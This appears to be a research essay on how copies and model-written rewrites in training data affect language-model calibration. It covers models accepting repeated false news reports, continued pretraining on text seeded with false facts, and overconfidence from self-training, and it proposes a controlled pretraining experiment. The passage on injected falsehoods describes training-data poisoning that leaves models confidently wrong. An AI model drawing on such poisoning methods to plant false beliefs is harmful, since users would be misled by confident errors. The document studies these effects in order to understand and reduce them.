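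The trained model might still make fewer false statements. The 180 facts that now appear twice make up 30% of the corpus instead of 18%, so the model would probably state them more often, as in the experiments by Miao and Kearns. But if someone asked about a birthday that the corpus never mentions, the model would still have to guess.

More accurate rewriting would make the apparent improvement larger. Without the 20 errors, the monofact rate would fall to 100 ÷ 1,200, or 8.3%. An error rate of 10% is probably too high for close paraphrases. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) reports that a language model found a factual error in 15.1% of generated documents from a smaller run and 8.7% from a larger one. Documents usually contain many statements, so the error rate per statement would be lower.

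A program that traced all 200 rewrites to their sources could correct the count by counting each pair once, recovering the original 300 monofacts in 1,000 statements. But wrong links would make the count too high. If two reporters independently confirmed a fact and the program treated one report as a rewrite of the other, it would count the confirmed fact as a monofact.

A low monofact rate is not always desirable. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models on training sets of equal size to propose chemical formulas and edits to DNA sequences. Models trained on more examples that appeared only once found more correct answers that were absent from training. In a further test on the chemical formulas, these models also gave more false answers.

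The researchers then trained on the same chemical examples three or five times instead of once. Calibration error now rose with the monofact rate, and extra monofacts no longer led to more discoveries. Repetition can therefore affect calibration even when the set of facts stays the same, though this experiment used exact repetitions during fine-tuning, not rewrites in a pretraining corpus.

### Copies counted as confirmations

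Language models often treat repeated reports they read as separate evidence. In the news study discussed earlier, Metales and colleagues showed models 80 false claims about invented people, with supporting reports that named invented news outlets. The table gives the share of claims each model accepted as true.

| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 6% | 21% | 64% |
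| Three identical copies | 71% | 90% | 76% |
| Three in different words | 34% | 97% | 100% |
| Three in different words, with a note that they are rewrites of one story | 57% | 99% | 36% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted reworded reports more often than identical ones. This matters because ordinary deduplication removes identical copies but leaves rewrites. The models accepted true claims about invented people about as often as false ones, so they were responding to the reports rather than their own knowledge.

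Adding a note that the reports were copies or rewrites helped only some models. The two smaller ones did not become significantly more sceptical. Gemini 2.5 Pro became too sceptical. Given a note that three identical reports came from one story, it rejected all the claims, including true ones it might have accepted from a single report.

Training on copies is different from reading them, and Metales and colleagues also tested it by fine-tuning a small model on a stream of claims. Each false claim had one original report and ten exact copies. The model learned 86% of the false claims about invented people when it trained on every copy, and 83% when it trained only on the first report. This difference could be due to chance. However, accepted claims were repeated later in training, so the model could see even a claim with a single report more than once. The test also recorded only whether the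 false answer ranked first, so it could not detect a rise in confidence.

*Layer of Truth* (2025) continued the pretraining of language models on text that included false versions of known facts. The models preferred the false answer 5% to 9% of the time when false claims made up a tenth of the mixture, and 27% to 33% of the time when false claims made up half. The added falsehoods mostly moved probability from the right answer to the wrong one, and did not make the models more undecided. A model exposed to enough copies of an error may therefore become confidently wrong without first showing doubt that users could notice.

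### Five rounds of self-training

The most detailed measurements of confidence come from *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026). The researchers had Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, answer 3,000 trivia questions, then fine-tuned it on its own answers, going through them twice. They did this for five rounds, with each new model answering the same questions. They tested the models on 600 separate multiple-choice questions and ran the whole experiment three times.

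The original model answered 57.3% of the test questions correctly, but its average confidence was 96.3%, so almost any change that made it less confident would reduce its calibration error. Sumit and colleagues therefore first chose a temperature that made the original model roughly calibrated, then kept it fixed to see how far later models drifted.

| Measure | Original model | After five rounds |
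|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.573 | 0.567 |
| AUROC | 0.711 | 0.704 |
| Average confidence minus accuracy | about 0 | +0.049 |
| Accuracy on the surest fifth of answers | 0.867 | 0.800 |

Accuracy and the overall ranking barely changed, but the model became about five points overconfident. Its most confident answers, which a user would be least likely to check, also became less reliable. Among the 120 questions in the most confident fifth, the average number of right answers fell from 104 to 96.

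Self-training doesn't have to cause this. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 80% and trains on random samples of its own answers. About 80% of the samples will be "Paris", so on average training leaves the probability unchanged. Sumit and colleagues identified two features of the procedure that shift it. The model trained twice on a single sampled answer to each question, which made that answer more likely. It also generated answers by top-p sampling, which discards the least likely words. At the setting used, the model always chose the most likely word if that word's probability was at least 95%. This happened at 73% of steps at first and 90% after five rounds.

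To separate these causes, the researchers measured entropy, which is low when a model concentrates its probability on a few words. The table gives the share of entropy the model kept in an average round.

| Training procedure | Entropy kept per round | Confidence minus accuracy after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.795 | +0.049 |
| No top-p sampling (one run) | 0.856 | +0.026 |
| Each answer used once | 0.944 | −0.017 |
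| Half the answers, each used twice | 0.881 | −0.003 |
| Each answer used once, no top-p sampling (one run) | 1.003 | −0.073 |
| Half the answers replaced with reference answers | 1.313 | −0.190 |

Using each answer twice caused most of the fall in entropy, and top-p sampling caused the rest. The fourth row is a check on whether the model had simply trained too long. That run had as many training steps as the run that used each answer once, but its entropy fell faster, so the repetition itself had an effect.

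Removing both causes kept the entropy flat, but calibration was still poor, with the model seven points underconfident on the test. Replacing half of the model's answers with reference answers from the question sets made it 19 points underconfident.

Much of the drift was easy to reverse. Sumit and colleagues chose a new temperature after each round without using the correct answers. For standard self-training, this gave almost the same calibration error as a temperature fitted to those answers. Adjusting the temperature does not reliably correct the decline among the highest-confidence answers, because that is a ranking problem.

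The experiment was limited mostly to one small model and one set of multiple-choice questions, though a new temperature also corrected most of the drift in a partial repeat with an 8-billion-parameter model.

Its results also carry over only partly to pretraining on other models' rewrites. A rewriter's text is not sampled from the model being trained, so the argument that self-training is neutral on average does not apply. Even a single pass could pull the new model towards the rewriter's habits. Ten rewrites of one book resemble several passes over the same content, but their different wording could weaken the effect of repetition. If rewriters also use top-p sampling, their text will contain fewer unlikely words than their probabilities imply.

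Pretraining corpora also keep a large amount of human text. The closest comparison in the table is the run with reference answers, which left the model underconfident, so even the direction of the effect is hard to predict. Any change that rewrites caused in a base model might also be smaller than the changes from later conversational training.

According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), Zhu and colleagues found in 2023 that the main causes of miscalibration were synthetic data and instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. But synthetic data includes much besides rewrites of human works, so this finding does not establish how rewrites affect calibration.

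### An experiment that would decide the question

A direct test would be to pretrain several models from scratch on the same human text, adding different text about a set of invented facts for each model. Each fact would have one source, and researchers would put an error in 10% of the sources. The corpora would contain the same number of tokens.

| Corpus | Texts added for each fact |
|---|---|
| Source only | The source, plus ten texts on unrelated subjects |
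| Copies | The source and ten exact copies |
| Rewrites | The source and ten rewrites by different language models |
| Independent reports | The source and ten separate reports, each with its own 10% chance of error |

The most important comparison is between the last two corpora, which mention each fact equally often. If the rewriters neither corrected nor added errors, a model whose confidence matched how often the text made each claim would be nearly 100% confident about the facts in the rewrites, but right about only 90% of them. With independent reports, it would be about 90% confident and right almost every time, because the errors would rarely agree. A model might instead learn to give less weight to texts that closely resemble one another, which would narrow the gap between its confidence and accuracy.

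With 2,000 facts in each corpus, researchers could measure an accuracy of 90% to within about 1.3 points, which is precise enough to detect a ten-point gap. They would need to repeat the training from different random starting points. Models with about a billion parameters, like those Niklaus and colleagues used to compare kinds of rewriting, would be large enough for a first result.

The tests should measure expected calibration error and AUROC separately, both before and after training for conversation. They should include questions about facts the corpus never mentions, to check whether rewrites make a model guess more often. They should also record whether the model gives a vaguer but true answer when its confidence is low, such as the right century instead of a wrong date. *It's All Training* (2026) treats this as useful behaviour in a model trained entirely on synthetic text based on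 Wikipedia.

Two more training runs would show whether tracing rewrites to their sources is worth the effort. In the first, researchers would trace the rewrites and give each one very little weight. In the second, they would use a detector to give all machine-written text the same low weight. The rest of the training text would need to include ordinary machine-written pages, so that the detector had something besides rewrites to find. If both runs reduced overconfidence equally and left the model equally capable, a developer could use the detector instead of tracing rewrites.
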